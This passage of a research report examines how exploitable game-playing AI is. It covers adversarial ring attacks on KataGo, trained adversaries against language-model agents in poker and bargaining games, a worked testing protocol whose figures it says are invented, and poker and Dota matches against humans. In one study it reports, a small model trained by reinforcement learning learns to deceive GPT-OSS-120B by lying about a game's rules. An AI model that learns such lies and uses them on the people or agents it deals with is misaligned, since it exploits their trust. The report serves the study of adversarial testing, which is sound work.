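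KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points at each step. If this caused the mistakes with rings, a vision transformer might avoid them, since it can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch through self-play. It won two of three games against professionals, and they estimate that it plays slightly above the best human level at 65,536 visits. A newly trained cyclic adversary beat it in 78 percent of games at that setting.

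Training the adversary took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer, because the adversary started from the original adversary, which had itself taken a lot of computation to train, while the transformer's training run was short. The additional training took about 73 percent as much computation as the transformer's training. This experiment shows that changing the network did not remove the weakness, but it doesn't show that the weakness could be found with little computation.

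### What the defences achieved

The defences worked well against known attacks. Over the nine rounds, learning to resist the adversaries took 282 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day), while training the adversaries took 5,114. A program can learn to resist an existing attack with fairly little compute, but testing it against the same attack is then weak evidence that it can resist new ones.

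Defending the program also increased the compute needed for some attacks. Against the 2022 KataGo, the original adversary reached a 94 percent win rate at 4,096 visits after about 1,200 GPU-days of training. Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that reaching 90 percent against the May 2023 network would take about 10,000 GPU-days. Such forecasts are unreliable, since an adversary can stall for a long time in training and then suddenly improve. The larger-ring adversary needed only 293 GPU-days beyond the version it started from to win 75 percent of games against the May 2024 network.

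At 4,096 visits, the undefended 2022 network beat the nine-round defended program in 66 percent of games. But the best adversary tested at that setting won 97 percent of games against the 2022 network and only 59 percent against the defended program, despite using more computation. The defended program therefore seems less exploitable even though it did worse in head-to-head play, though a better attack could change the comparison.

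KataGo still makes mistakes that an amateur would avoid. A human can usually stop a cyclic attack by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is in danger. Pelrine also repeated several of the new attacks by hand. He beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt with the larger ring, and found the transformer the easiest to beat. The gift exploit was harder to copy, and he succeeded with it only when KataGo did not search.

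### Why the weakness persists

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that plays only against itself may rarely see certain positions, and may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on ring-shaped groups. Convolutional networks are less likely to be the cause, because the transformer also became vulnerable to rings early in its training and remained so as it got stronger.

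But this is partly an argument by elimination. All the programs in these experiments learned in much the same way, so the cause could also be a broader problem with neural networks. A more direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program by another method, such as playing against a varied population of opponents, and attack it with the same budget. Tseng and colleagues suggested this kind of training but did not try it.

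The evidence only partly supports another possibility, that KataGo has a narrow blind spot and is otherwise sound. Most of the attacks that work well against deep search use rings, which are rare in ordinary games, and the original adversary won with them only on boards of at least 12 by 12. But the gift exploit does not use a ring, and neither did the cyclic adversary's early wins. Training on one version of the ring has also not reliably protected KataGo against other versions that humans would treat the same way.

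A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, research organisation FAR.AI's summary of the work, suggests that some of the newer attacks exploit a limited search horizon. In this account, the network's initial evaluation misses a disaster many moves ahead, and too little of the search then goes to the moves that would reveal it. This fits the gift attack, which becomes much less effective above about 1,000 visits. It explains the larger ring less convincingly, because that attack still beat KataGo in most games at 65,536 visits.

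The tests may also make KataGo look weaker because the program is frozen and can't learn from its losses. A human who lost one ring of stones this way would watch for the next, but KataGo can fall for the same attack repeatedly. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still learning. KataGo's patches did something similar over months, but new adversaries beat each updated network that the researchers tested. Faster updates might work better. Freezing the program can explain why an exploit keeps working, but not why KataGo misses a defence that a beginner could find without having lost to the attack.

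### KataGo since 2025

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still cites these attacks as examples of imperfections in superhuman programs. Developers have continued to update KataGo. *CheatBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents cheat at tasks, uses KataGo version 1.18.2 as a Go opponent, with a network of the same design as the ones Tseng and colleagues attacked. It does not measure how exploitable KataGo is. No study published since Tseng and colleagues' appears to have trained new adversaries against KataGo's latest networks, so it is unknown whether those networks would resist a new attack.

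Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours plus 30 seconds per move after that. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes how, in his first win, Shin used a long opening sequence to reduce the space in which KataGo could catch up, then protected his lead.

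Shin played ordinary strong Go, so the match is better evidence of KataGo's general strength under those conditions than of the ring weakness. Shin, the best player in the world, still lost a game with a two-stone advantage, whereas Pelrine had used the cyclic exploit to beat an earlier KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

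## Testing language-model agents against opponents that adapt

Researchers attacked KataGo by freezing a copy and training an adversary against it. The same method works on a language model, but the tester first has to decide what counts as the agent, because the model's strategy in a game depends on its instructions, the conversation so far and the settings that control its replies. *LLM Active Alignment* (2026) treats the strategy as a rule that gives probabilities over sequences of words for every possible prompt and history, so it can't be written out as a table.

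Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, had three open-weight models with 12 to 14 billion parameters play five small games. In Kuhn poker, OLMo-2 always took the same action in a given seat with given options, whatever card it held. With an earlier version of the prompt, it had ignored the situation in at most 37 percent of its decisions. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, changed in the opposite direction. Results also depended on temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. At temperature 0, the model's action never depended on the state of the game in 16 of 46 combinations of model, game and opponent, compared with 5 at temperature 0.2. An exploitability figure measured with one prompt and group of settings might therefore not hold for the same model with others.

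The model's action probabilities may also be hidden, since many providers return only its answer. Estimating one probability to within five percentage points by counting repeated replies can take about 385 calls. Local best response would need an estimate for each of the 1,326 possible poker hands, or about 510,000 calls for a single decision. An adversary that learns only by playing doesn't need these estimates.

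A language model can adjust within a match because its prompt includes the earlier rounds. If its weights are frozen, the way it adjusts is still part of a fixed strategy, as it was for the rock-paper-scissors programs that counted moves. *AlphaExploitem* measures this kind of adjustment by testing a poker agent with and without access to its record of earlier hands. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) gives conditions under which reasoning models eventually play close to an equilibrium in an endlessly repeated game, but an opponent could win a great deal before then.

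Updating the weights during a contest does not necessarily protect an agent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small Gemma models on repeated two-choice games. One model updated its weights every 20 rounds. The other updated only every 100 rounds, so its training rewarded it for influencing what its opponent learned. In three competitive games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the slower learner steered the faster one into outcomes that favoured the slower learner. Scores are also hard to interpret when all the agents are changing. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) points out that a real improvement can look like a failure if the opponents have improved too. Freezing the agent under test avoids this problem.

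### A small model trained to exploit a larger one

The main direct test dates from November 2025. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B. The two played ten rounds at a time of a bargaining game called Trust-and-Split:

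1. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1.
2. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie.
3. Both players secretly choose how many coins to ask for. If they ask for a and b coins, the first receives 10a / max(10, a + b).
4. The game reveals the hands and requests before the next round.

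If both players are honest and give all ten coins to whoever has the winning hand, each averages 50 points a round, since they win equally often. If both always ask for all ten coins, they get five each, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

The smaller model was trained with reinforcement learning. It played games in groups, with the same random starting conditions for every game in a group, and training reinforced the choices it made in games where it earned more than in the rest of the group. GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort and was never updated. Each of the three training runs took about 56 hours on one H100 GPU.

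The smaller model did badly at first. After about 50 training steps it began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and from then on its reward rose while the larger model's fell. One of its tricks was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it would claim that scissors beats rock, so it valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. The larger model accepted this. In the example Piche and colleagues print, it worked through the arithmetic without considering whether the message was deceptive.

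The lie can hurt the victim far more than it helps the liar. The coins are worth only 1 point each to the liar, who gets at most 10 points instead of the 5 it would get if both asked for everything, while the victim can lose 50. A separate attacker, trained in a single run against GPT-5 nano at low reasoning effort, learned the same lie and began to win after about 150 steps. Both targets used little reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether more reasoning would have exposed the lie.

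Piche and colleagues contrast GPT-OSS-120B with a Qwen agent that they trained on this game by a method called Advantage Alignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens a move according to its advantage, which is how much better the player did afterwards than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the other player:

weight on move at time t = A₁(t) + βγ A₂(t) × [sum over earlier times k of γ^(t−k) A₁(k)]

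A₁ and A₂ are the agent's and the other player's advantages, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ makes older rounds count for less. If the agent has recently done well, the bracket is positive and training favours moves that help the other player, whereas if it has done badly, training favours moves that hurt them. The resulting agent usually cooperates, punishes a greedy opponent and returns to cooperation when the opponent does.

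The table shows average points per round against agents that ordinary reinforcement learning had made greedy.

| Agent | Its own points | Greedy opponent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to maximize the two players' total | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Another greedy agent | 27.5 | 27.5 |

No agent can average more than 27.5 points a round against an opponent that always asks for everything, so the Advantage Alignment agent fell only about 1.3 points short of the maximum. Piche and colleagues also trained new attackers against frozen copies of the agent. In eight runs, the attackers learned to cooperate because they could not earn more by exploiting it.

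The comparison with GPT-OSS-120B is uneven because the Advantage Alignment agent had trained extensively on this game, while the larger model had only its instructions. Advantage Alignment also produced greedy agents in two of its eight training runs.

Trust-and-Split is not a zero-sum game, so the exploitability formula for zero-sum games does not apply to it. An attacker that maximizes its own reward may not minimize its victim's. GPT-OSS-120B's losses show that it is vulnerable to this kind of attacker, but one that tried to minimize GPT-OSS-120B's reward might hurt it more.

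### Negotiators and fixed sets of hostile opponents

An agent trained against particular models can learn habits that work mainly on those models. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained small models as sellers against frozen copies of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them on two new buyers, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Scores ran from −0.3 for no deal to 1 for the seller's best possible contract. One 2.3-billion-parameter seller improved by 0.050 overall, but most of that gain came from one buyer, which can't be seen from the overall score alone. It scored 0.175 higher against the GPT buyer than against Claude, while the gap for other sellers of that size was between 0.032 and 0.079.

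Some evaluations use a fixed set of hostile opponents instead of training new ones. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gave seller models hostile personas, one of which insulted and threatened the buyer. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning earned almost nothing as a buyer against one of these personas. This result helps measure average performance against difficult opponents, but the sellers' instructions were not adapted to the buyer's weaknesses.

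*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) defines "exploitability" as the average amount by which a fixed set of adversaries beats a fair payoff, and acknowledges that this does not measure the true worst case. The paper's trained models score zero in Kuhn poker. However, an agent could also score zero under this formula if one adversary beat the fair payoff by 0.3 and two others each fell 0.15 short of it. Computing an exact best response to the agent's estimated probabilities would avoid this problem.

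Security researchers have found more generally that defences do worse against attackers who adapt to them than against a fixed set of attacks.

No published study appears to have estimated the exploitability of a 2026 frontier model's own play, either by exact calculation or by training an adversary to beat it. Tabacof and Joglekar trained against GPT-5.5, but their reported results are against other buyers. Ratings such as those from Kaggle's Game Arena measure average performance. *Game Arena* (2026) recommends games partly because players must respond to each other's decisions, but responding during a game is much less demanding than training for weeks to beat one opponent.

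### Losing to an equilibrium player

Several studies in 2026 compared language models with near-equilibrium play, most of them in poker. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had 14 models each play 5,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium. They used AIVAT, a method that removes much of the luck from the results and so needs about a tenth as many hands. The best model, GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting, lost 160 thousandths of a big blind (mBB) per hand. GPT-4 lost 1,362 mBB per hand, about twice as much as a program that folded whenever it could.

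These losses are also lower bounds on exploitability, but the true values may be much higher. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 mBB per hand, far less than the 4,020 that local best response won from Slumbot's 2016 version. A language model that loses less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot does could still be more exploitable than Slumbot.

Provost and colleagues explain why by separating two kinds of mistake. Some actions, such as needlessly folding a very strong hand, lose money even against an equilibrium player. Other mistakes come from taking reasonable actions at the wrong frequencies. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors is a frequency mistake, and the uniform player never punishes it. GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponent either, so a match against it measures only the first kind of mistake.

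The models also made frequency mistakes. Facing an opening raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best hands and called with almost everything else it played. An observant opponent could therefore fold to most of its re-raises. Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable because they randomize too little, but their benchmark does not measure how exploitable they are.

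In *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies*, Wang, Beardsell and colleagues (2026) asked models in eight configurations for the probability of each action in poker situations and compared the answers with a commercial solver's. The average error per action was 0.211, where 0 is a perfect match. Giving the models short rules derived from the solver's play reduced it to 0.100. More reasoning did not always reduce the error; without the rules, GPT-5.5's error was 0.158 at its low reasoning setting and 0.186 at its high one.

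Kingston and colleagues stress that a strategy's distance from equilibrium does not measure how much money it loses. A game can have several equilibria. In one equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 never bets first. In another, player 1 always bets the king and bets the jack a third of the time. Neither strategy is exploitable, but they differ as much as possible when player 1 holds a king. A model that played one perfectly would appear to play badly if the tester compared it with the other. Such a comparison also treats an action that takes advantage of a weak opponent as an error.

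Nie, Luo and colleagues avoided this problem in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) by calculating exploitability from strategies that a language model wrote out. They gave Qwen3.5-9B random zero-sum payoff tables and asked for each player's probability of choosing each action. An answer succeeded if its exploitability, scaled to run from 0 to 1, was below 0.10, and the model had four attempts. It succeeded on 34 percent of tables with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five, although it did very well on familiar textbook games. After training on solved games with two or three actions, it succeeded on 61 percent of tables with five.

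This does measure exploitability, but only that of a small model's written answers. Misaki and Akiba found that a model that states the right probabilities may not follow them when it plays.

### Beliefs and actions

To exploit an opponent, an agent must infer the opponent's strategy and then choose a good reply. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) examined these steps separately. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B played repeated two-action games against an opponent that chose its moves with fixed probabilities. The researchers trained simple statistical models, known as probes, to estimate those probabilities from the language model's internal activity just before it moved. They call this estimate the model's internal belief.

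They then calculated the best response to that estimate, which would have scored higher than the model's own play in about 95 percent of games. For Llama, acting on the estimate would have achieved 96 percent of the possible improvement over its own play. Llama had covered only 34 percent of the distance from random play to the best response. Most of its shortfall therefore came from choosing a poor action despite having useful information about the opponent. The same pattern appeared when the researchers used the probabilities the models stated in words.

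Putting the internal belief into the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but did not reliably improve their payoffs. Directly altering the internal activity moved play towards the expected strategy in about 70 percent of trials in the repeated games, compared with 50 percent by chance. One cause of bad choices was a preference for particular action letters, whatever the payoffs.

Kingston and colleagues found a similar mismatch in card and dice games. Judged by the beliefs that would be correct against an equilibrium opponent, their models' stated beliefs about hidden information were less accurate, on average, than those of a player who never updated. In cases where the models' actions usually responded to the situation, Qwen's actions suited its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, Mistral's 17 points more often, and OLMo's slightly less often. Some of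 the mismatch could arise because the prompt that asked for a belief described an unexploitable opponent, while the prompt that asked for an action did not describe the opponent.

Acting on its beliefs more reliably would help a model beat fixed opponents but would not necessarily make it less exploitable. A player that always best-responds to the opponent's past moves is predictable, like the move-counting program in rock-paper-scissors. Sobotka and colleagues identify another possible weakness. Llama's internal activity represented the first and most recent rounds more clearly than those in between, so an opponent might establish a pattern early, break it in the middle and return to it near the end. They did not test this attack.

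### Adding expert rules in PokerSkill

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tries to improve a language model's choices without retraining it. A program classifies each poker situation and gives the model only the relevant advice from a library of expert rules. It also gives each hand a budget for attack and defence. Larger bets use up more of this budget, and what remains determines which actions the model may choose from.

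The table shows average losses to GTO Wizard AI in mBB per hand, with standard errors. The intervals for the improvements follow from those errors.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill | Improvement, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 132 ± 25 | 57 ± 21 | 75 (11 to 139) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 204 ± 44 | 80 ± 29 | 124 (21 to 227) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 170 ± 28 | 87 ± 64 | 83 (−54 to 220) |

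A program that used the rules alone, always taking the first permitted action, lost 132 ± 19. GPT-5.5 with the rules therefore did better than GPT-5.5 alone or the rules alone. The improvement for Claude Opus 4.7 could be due to chance.

All these results come from play against one opponent that does not adapt, so PokerSkill's exploitability is still unknown. The rules probably correct some frequency mistakes, but they could also make the agent easier to predict. Li, Wang and Huang have released the code, and an opponent who studied it could look for sequences of bets that exhaust the defence budget and force too many folds. Training an adversary against the complete system would test this.

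### A protocol for testing a language-model agent

The following protocol tests average performance and searches for weaknesses. It assumes a two-player zero-sum game without draws, and all its results are invented.

1. **Freeze the agent.** Record the exact model version, prompt, temperature, reasoning effort, tools and memory. Start each game in a new conversation, unless the agent will carry memory between games in actual use. Decide which messages the rules allow, including lies.
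2. **Measure win rates against fixed opponents.** Play 400 games against each of four opponents, with equal numbers in each seat. Suppose the agent wins 71, 64, 58 and 55 percent, for an average of 62 percent.
3. **Train adversaries at stated budgets.** Give separate adversaries 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 training games against the frozen agent. State the computing power, the learning method and what the adversaries can see.
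4. **Choose the best checkpoint.** Save 20 versions of each adversary during training and play 100 selection games with each. Keep the version that wins most often.
5. **Play fresh games.** Fix the chosen adversary and play 400 new games with new random starting conditions. Report only these games as its result.

The first step is harder when the developer hosts the model, because the developer may update it. Li, Wang and Huang warn that their results may change for this reason. Repeating some of the early games at the end of the test can reveal a large change in the model.

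Evaluations should report the results against each fixed opponent as well as the average. Mammadli (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, found that models' performance varied significantly with the game and the opponent. In *Alpha-Kitten* (2026), which tested agents on the card game Exploding Kittens, the agent with the most total wins was not the one that beat the most opponents.

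Suppose the chosen adversaries produce these results:

| Training games | Wins in 100 selection games | Wins in 400 fresh games | 95% interval for fresh games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57 | 188 (47%) | 42 to 52% |
| 10,000 | 61 | 212 (53%) | 48 to 58% |
| 100,000 | 66 | 236 (59%) | 54 to 64% |

For a win rate p over n independent games, the approximate interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95 percent confidence interval for the strongest adversary's win rate over 400 games is 0.59 ± 1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41/400), or 59 percent plus or minus about 5 points. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the adversary averages 0.18 points per game, with an interval of about 0.08 to 0.28. This average is an estimated lower bound on the agent's exploitability. The agent's win rate averages 62 percent against the fixed opponents but is only 41 percent against this adversary.

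The selection games must not count towards the final result because the tester chose the adversary partly for its luck in them. Suppose all 20 versions have a true win rate of 50 percent. In 100 games, each version's number of wins will typically differ from 50 by about 5. The best of the 20 will win about 59 games on average, and the chance that at least one will win 60 or more is about 44 percent. The tester would seem to have found a weakness in the agent, even though no version had an advantage over it. In fresh games, the chosen version would win 50 percent on average. Adding the selection games to the fresh ones would bring back some of the error.

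Tabacof and Joglekar decided in advance which training step to test, rather than choosing one based on results. This is a sound alternative, though it may miss the strongest version of an adversary.

The same problem arises if the tester runs fresh games for all three adversaries and reports only the best result. To avoid this, the tester can decide beforehand that the largest budget is the main test, or widen the intervals to allow for three comparisons. Widening changes the interval for 59 percent to about 53 to 65 percent.

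The formula also assumes that games are independent. If the agent remembers earlier games in a session, one successful trick may win several games in a row. If the 400 games come from 40 sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between games in the same session, the interval widens to about 52 to 66 percent. Tabacof and Joglekar had a similar problem because their 1,152 negotiations used only 64 sets of random starting conditions. They calculated their intervals by resampling whole sets, so the 18 negotiations in each set did not count as independent evidence.

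## Which measure predicts how an agent will do in a real contest

Suppose an agent wins 62 percent of its games against a fixed pool of opponents and 41 percent against a trained adversary. It has a good chance of winning a tournament if the other entrants resemble the pool and know nothing about the agent, but a poor chance if they have practised against a copy of it for a month. Which figure better predicts its result depends on how long the contest lasts, whether opponents can study the agent, whether the agent can change, how many players there are, and whether one side's loss is always the other's gain.

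Length matters because learning during a contest is expensive. Suppose a poker player spends n hands working out an opponent's strategy, loses c per hand while doing so, and wins e per hand from then on. Over N hands, the player comes out ahead only if

e(N − n) > cn

Suppose an opponent loses 100 mBB per hand for 1,000 hands while learning an agent's weakness, then gains 50 mBB per hand by exploiting it. The opponent needs more than 3,000 hands in total to profit, so the weakness does no harm in a shorter match. An opponent who can practise on a copy of the agent beforehand avoids the early losses and may profit even in a short match.

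| Contest | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A tournament of fixed entrants that have not studied the agent | Average result against likely entrants |
| A long match against people who adapt | Result against adversaries that learn from a similar number of games |
| A frozen agent that opponents can copy or query freely | The most that a well-funded adversary can win |
| A long contest in which the developer can repair the agent | How fast new adversaries find weaknesses, compared with how fast repairs arrive |
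| Three or more players | Average result over many line-ups, and losses to opponents who work together |
| Players with some interests in common | The agent's own payoff with both cooperative and selfish partners |

### Opponents who choose second

The main argument for exploitability is that opponents choose their strategies after the developer has fixed the agent's strategy and released it, often after watching its games or running its code. Exploitability accounts for this order, whereas an average over a pool is calculated as if opponents would play the same way whatever agent the developer released.

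The pool also changes once somebody finds a weakness, because other players can copy the attack. Suppose an agent wins 62 percent of games against ordinary opponents and 41 percent against those who know the attack. If a share q of its opponents know it, the agent's win rate is

62 − 21q percent

It falls below half once about 57 percent of opponents have learned the attack.

Low exploitability also protects an agent in a two-player zero-sum game without any forecast of who will turn up.

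### Matches against poker professionals

Tartanian7, a no-limit hold'em program from Carnegie Mellon University, won the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition and beat every other entrant by a statistically significant margin. In 2015 its successor, Claudico, played 80,000 hands against four of the best human specialists and lost about 92 mBB per hand.

Ganzfried (2015), one of its creators, calls the result "relatively decisive" in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*. It was significant at the 90 percent level but not at 95 percent, and Carnegie Mellon University announced a statistical tie.

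The professionals found a weakness in how Claudico read their bets. It had prepared replies only to certain bet sizes. If an opponent bet a fraction x of the pot, between two prepared sizes A and B, Claudico treated the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / [(B − A)(1 + x)]

and otherwise as B. Ganzfried gives the example of a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, when the nearest prepared sizes are a check and a quarter of the pot. Here x is 0.2, A is 0 and B is 0.25, so Claudico would treat the bet as a check one time in six. It would then play on with the wrong idea of the pot's size. In one hand it folded after putting in over half its chips, although a 25 percent chance of winning would have justified a call.

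Each mistake was unlikely, but Ganzfried points out that they add up when opponents know about them and try to cause them. Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, thought this was Claudico's biggest weakness. Claudico's creators had previously tested it only against other programs, most of which also played fixed approximations of an equilibrium and did not search for weaknesses.

The size of the loss is harder to reconcile with worst-case measurements. No estimate of Claudico's own exploitability appears to exist. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) classes it with the programs that play a simplified version of the game, and local best response won more than 3,000 mBB per hand from every program Lisý and Bowling tested that simplified the game by grouping hands. Claudico recalculated its strategy for the last betting round, which may have helped, but the professionals probably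 won far less than a worst-case opponent could have. One of them, Dong Kim, had won 139 mBB per hand from another leading human player over 15,000 hands, so Claudico lost at a lower rate than some experts do.

In late 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals and beat them by an estimated 486 mBB per hand. Only 11 finished the 3,000 hands they had agreed to play, and DeepStack beat 10 of those 11 by a statistically significant margin. The exception was Martin Sturc, who finished well ahead in chips. After correcting for luck, *DeepStack* estimates that the program outplayed Sturc by 70 mBB per hand, with a margin of error of 119.

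DeepStack's strategy did not adjust to its opponent, yet Sturc told CNN (2017) that the program was "adapting his gameplan". If an expert can make that mistake, 3,000 hands are probably too few to learn how to exploit the strategy. The professionals also did not specialize in the two-player game, as Brown and Sandholm (2017) note. The match is therefore better evidence of DeepStack's average performance than of how it would do against people who had studied it for months.

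Brown and Sandholm's own program, Libratus, faced a harder test in January 2017, when it played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists, including Kim and Jason Les from the Claudico match. It won 147 mBB per hand. There is no estimate of Libratus's exploitability in the full game either, but Brown and Sandholm calculated exploitability in smaller versions of poker, where they compared two ways of handling a bet that the program had not planned for. The program was less than a tenth as exploitable when it worked out a new reply to the actual bet as when it rounded the bet to a familiar size. Claudico's opponents had exploited this kind of rounding, so the improvement measured in the smaller games also mattered against people.

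Match results between programs could have favored a more exploitable strategy. When Brown and Sandholm removed rarely used actions from the later rounds of Libratus's stored strategy, its result against Baby Tartanian8 went from a loss of 8 ± 15 mBB per hand to a win of 18 ± 21. The change also made Libratus more predictable, and therefore more exploitable, and they did not use it in those rounds against the professionals.

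| Program | Hands | Result, mBB per hand | Changes during the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudico | 80,000 | −92 | Its creators removed some very large bets |
| DeepStack | 44,852 | +486 | None |
| Libratus | 120,000 | +147 | Overnight additions to its strategy |

The three margins cannot be used to rank the programs, because the opponents were so different. Libratus also had an advantage over the other programs. Each night it computed replies to some of the bet sizes that the professionals had used often and that were far from any it had prepared for. Steven Overly of *The Washington Post* reported that odd bet sizes had seemed to confuse the program, but that the weakness disappeared within a day or two. Kim told TribLive that the players were "literally one step behind Libratus every day", though he acknowledged that some of the weaknesses they thought they had found may never have existed.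 Still, the 147 mBB figure includes the effect of the nightly repairs, and a copy of Libratus that was not updated during the match might have won less.

### OpenAI Five against the public

A public trial can bring in thousands of opponents who each try something different. In April 2019, OpenAI held one for OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, and it held the trial to find out whether they could also beat the team version.

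OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams over four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it won 99.4 percent of them, counting games that the humans abandoned as wins. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that players worked together to catalogue its weaknesses and took 459 games to get their first win.

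The 99.4 percent win rate is an average over all the teams that chose to play, and a typical team played only two or three games. The most successful team's record matters more for judging the worst case. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten of the 42 games the bot lost, but neither news report gives the number of games that team lost. Ten wins in 12 games would mean that the team had found a repeatable way to win, while ten in 100 might only mean that good players win occasionally. The organizers of a public trial should therefore publish each team's full record and then have the best team play a new series.

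Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found an "easy-to-execute" exploit of the sort that beats hand-written game programs. That seems fair for exploits that people could find in four days. But a trained adversary could have had far more practice than the public did. OpenAI Five's games against people came to 10.7 years of play in total, and by GamesBeat's figures the program played more than that in two hours of training against itself. People had also used KataGo for three years before anyone exploited its blind spots, so four days of public games are weak evidence that OpenAI Five had none.

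The rules of a trial also determine which weaknesses people can exploit. OpenAI reported that at a 2018 exhibition, OpenAI Five won two games and then lost the third after the audience deliberately chose bad characters for it. This counts as a weakness only in a contest where opponents have some control over which characters the agent plays.

### What exploitability leaves out

In chess and Go, exploitability barely distinguishes one imperfect program from another. Suppose a Go program always makes the same move in the same position, and a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Go has no draws under the usual scoring, so perfect play wins from one of the two seats, and the game value in that seat is +1. If any sequence of moves beats the program there, its worst result is −1 and its exploitability is 2. In the other seat the game value is −1, so the program cannot do worse and its exploitability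 is 0. Every such program therefore has an average exploitability of 1 over both seats.

A champion with a single losing line therefore has an exploitability of 1, as does a program that resigns on its first move. Any program that plays imperfectly almost certainly has a losing line. The KataGo result was surprising because an adversary found one with so little compute, and because a person could learn to use it.

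Exploitability is more informative in poker, where a strategy can be slightly or badly exploitable, but it still predicts some rankings poorly. Davis and colleagues cite an experiment by Kevin Waugh in which a pool of Leduc poker strategies played one another. The correlation between exploitability and rank was only 0.15 when Waugh ranked the strategies by average winnings, and 0.30 when he repeatedly eliminated the weakest. All of the strategies were fixed, so none could look for another's weaknesses, which makes the experiment a good model of a tournament between programs but not of a match against Polk and Kim.

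Safe play can also be unprofitable. *AlphaExploitem* gives exact figures for an equilibrium strategy in Kuhn poker. Against a player who bets and calls only with a king, the strategy breaks even over the two seats, while a best response would win 0.25 chips per hand. Against a player who never bets or calls, it wins 0.14 chips per hand, while betting every time would win 1 chip per hand. If a contest rewards total winnings and has many weak entrants, the winner will often be an agent that exploits them.

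Finally, no real opponent has unlimited means, so an agent whose only weaknesses are extremely hard to find could be perfectly safe in practice.

### Measuring losses at a realistic budget

Davis and colleagues replace the perfect opponent with response functions of limited skill, and they recommend using several. A responder of intermediate strength could show which of two strategies is harder to exploit when a weak responder fails to exploit either and a very strong one beats both as badly as possible.

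They also give a condition under which the score is a guarantee. They call f a "pretty-good response" if the opponent never gains by misjudging the agent's strategy:

u₂(s₁, f(s₁)) ≥ u₂(s₁, f(s₁′)) for all strategies s₁ and s₁′

The left side of the condition is what the opponent wins by replying to the agent's true strategy, s₁, and the right side is what it wins by replying to a wrong guess, s₁′. When the condition holds in a zero-sum game, the agent earns, on average, at least its score against any opponent who uses f, even one who has misjudged the agent's strategy.

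An opponent who picks the best reply from a limited list meets this condition. Suppose an agent plays rock, paper and scissors 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and its opponent must choose between always playing rock and always playing scissors. The agent averages +0.1 against rock and +0.2 against scissors, so the opponent's best choice is rock. The agent is therefore guaranteed an average of at least +0.1 against this opponent, although its exploitability is 0.3. UCT, the search method in Davis and colleagues' experiments, does not have this guarantee, so their results with it are purely empirical.

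A tester who trains adversaries can plot how much the agent loses at each attacker budget. The curves for two agents can cross, as they did in Davis and colleagues' Leduc poker experiments.

The tester then has to decide which part of the curve matters. If a share p_b of future opponents will have budget b, the agent can expect

sum over budgets b of p_b × (agent's result at budget b)

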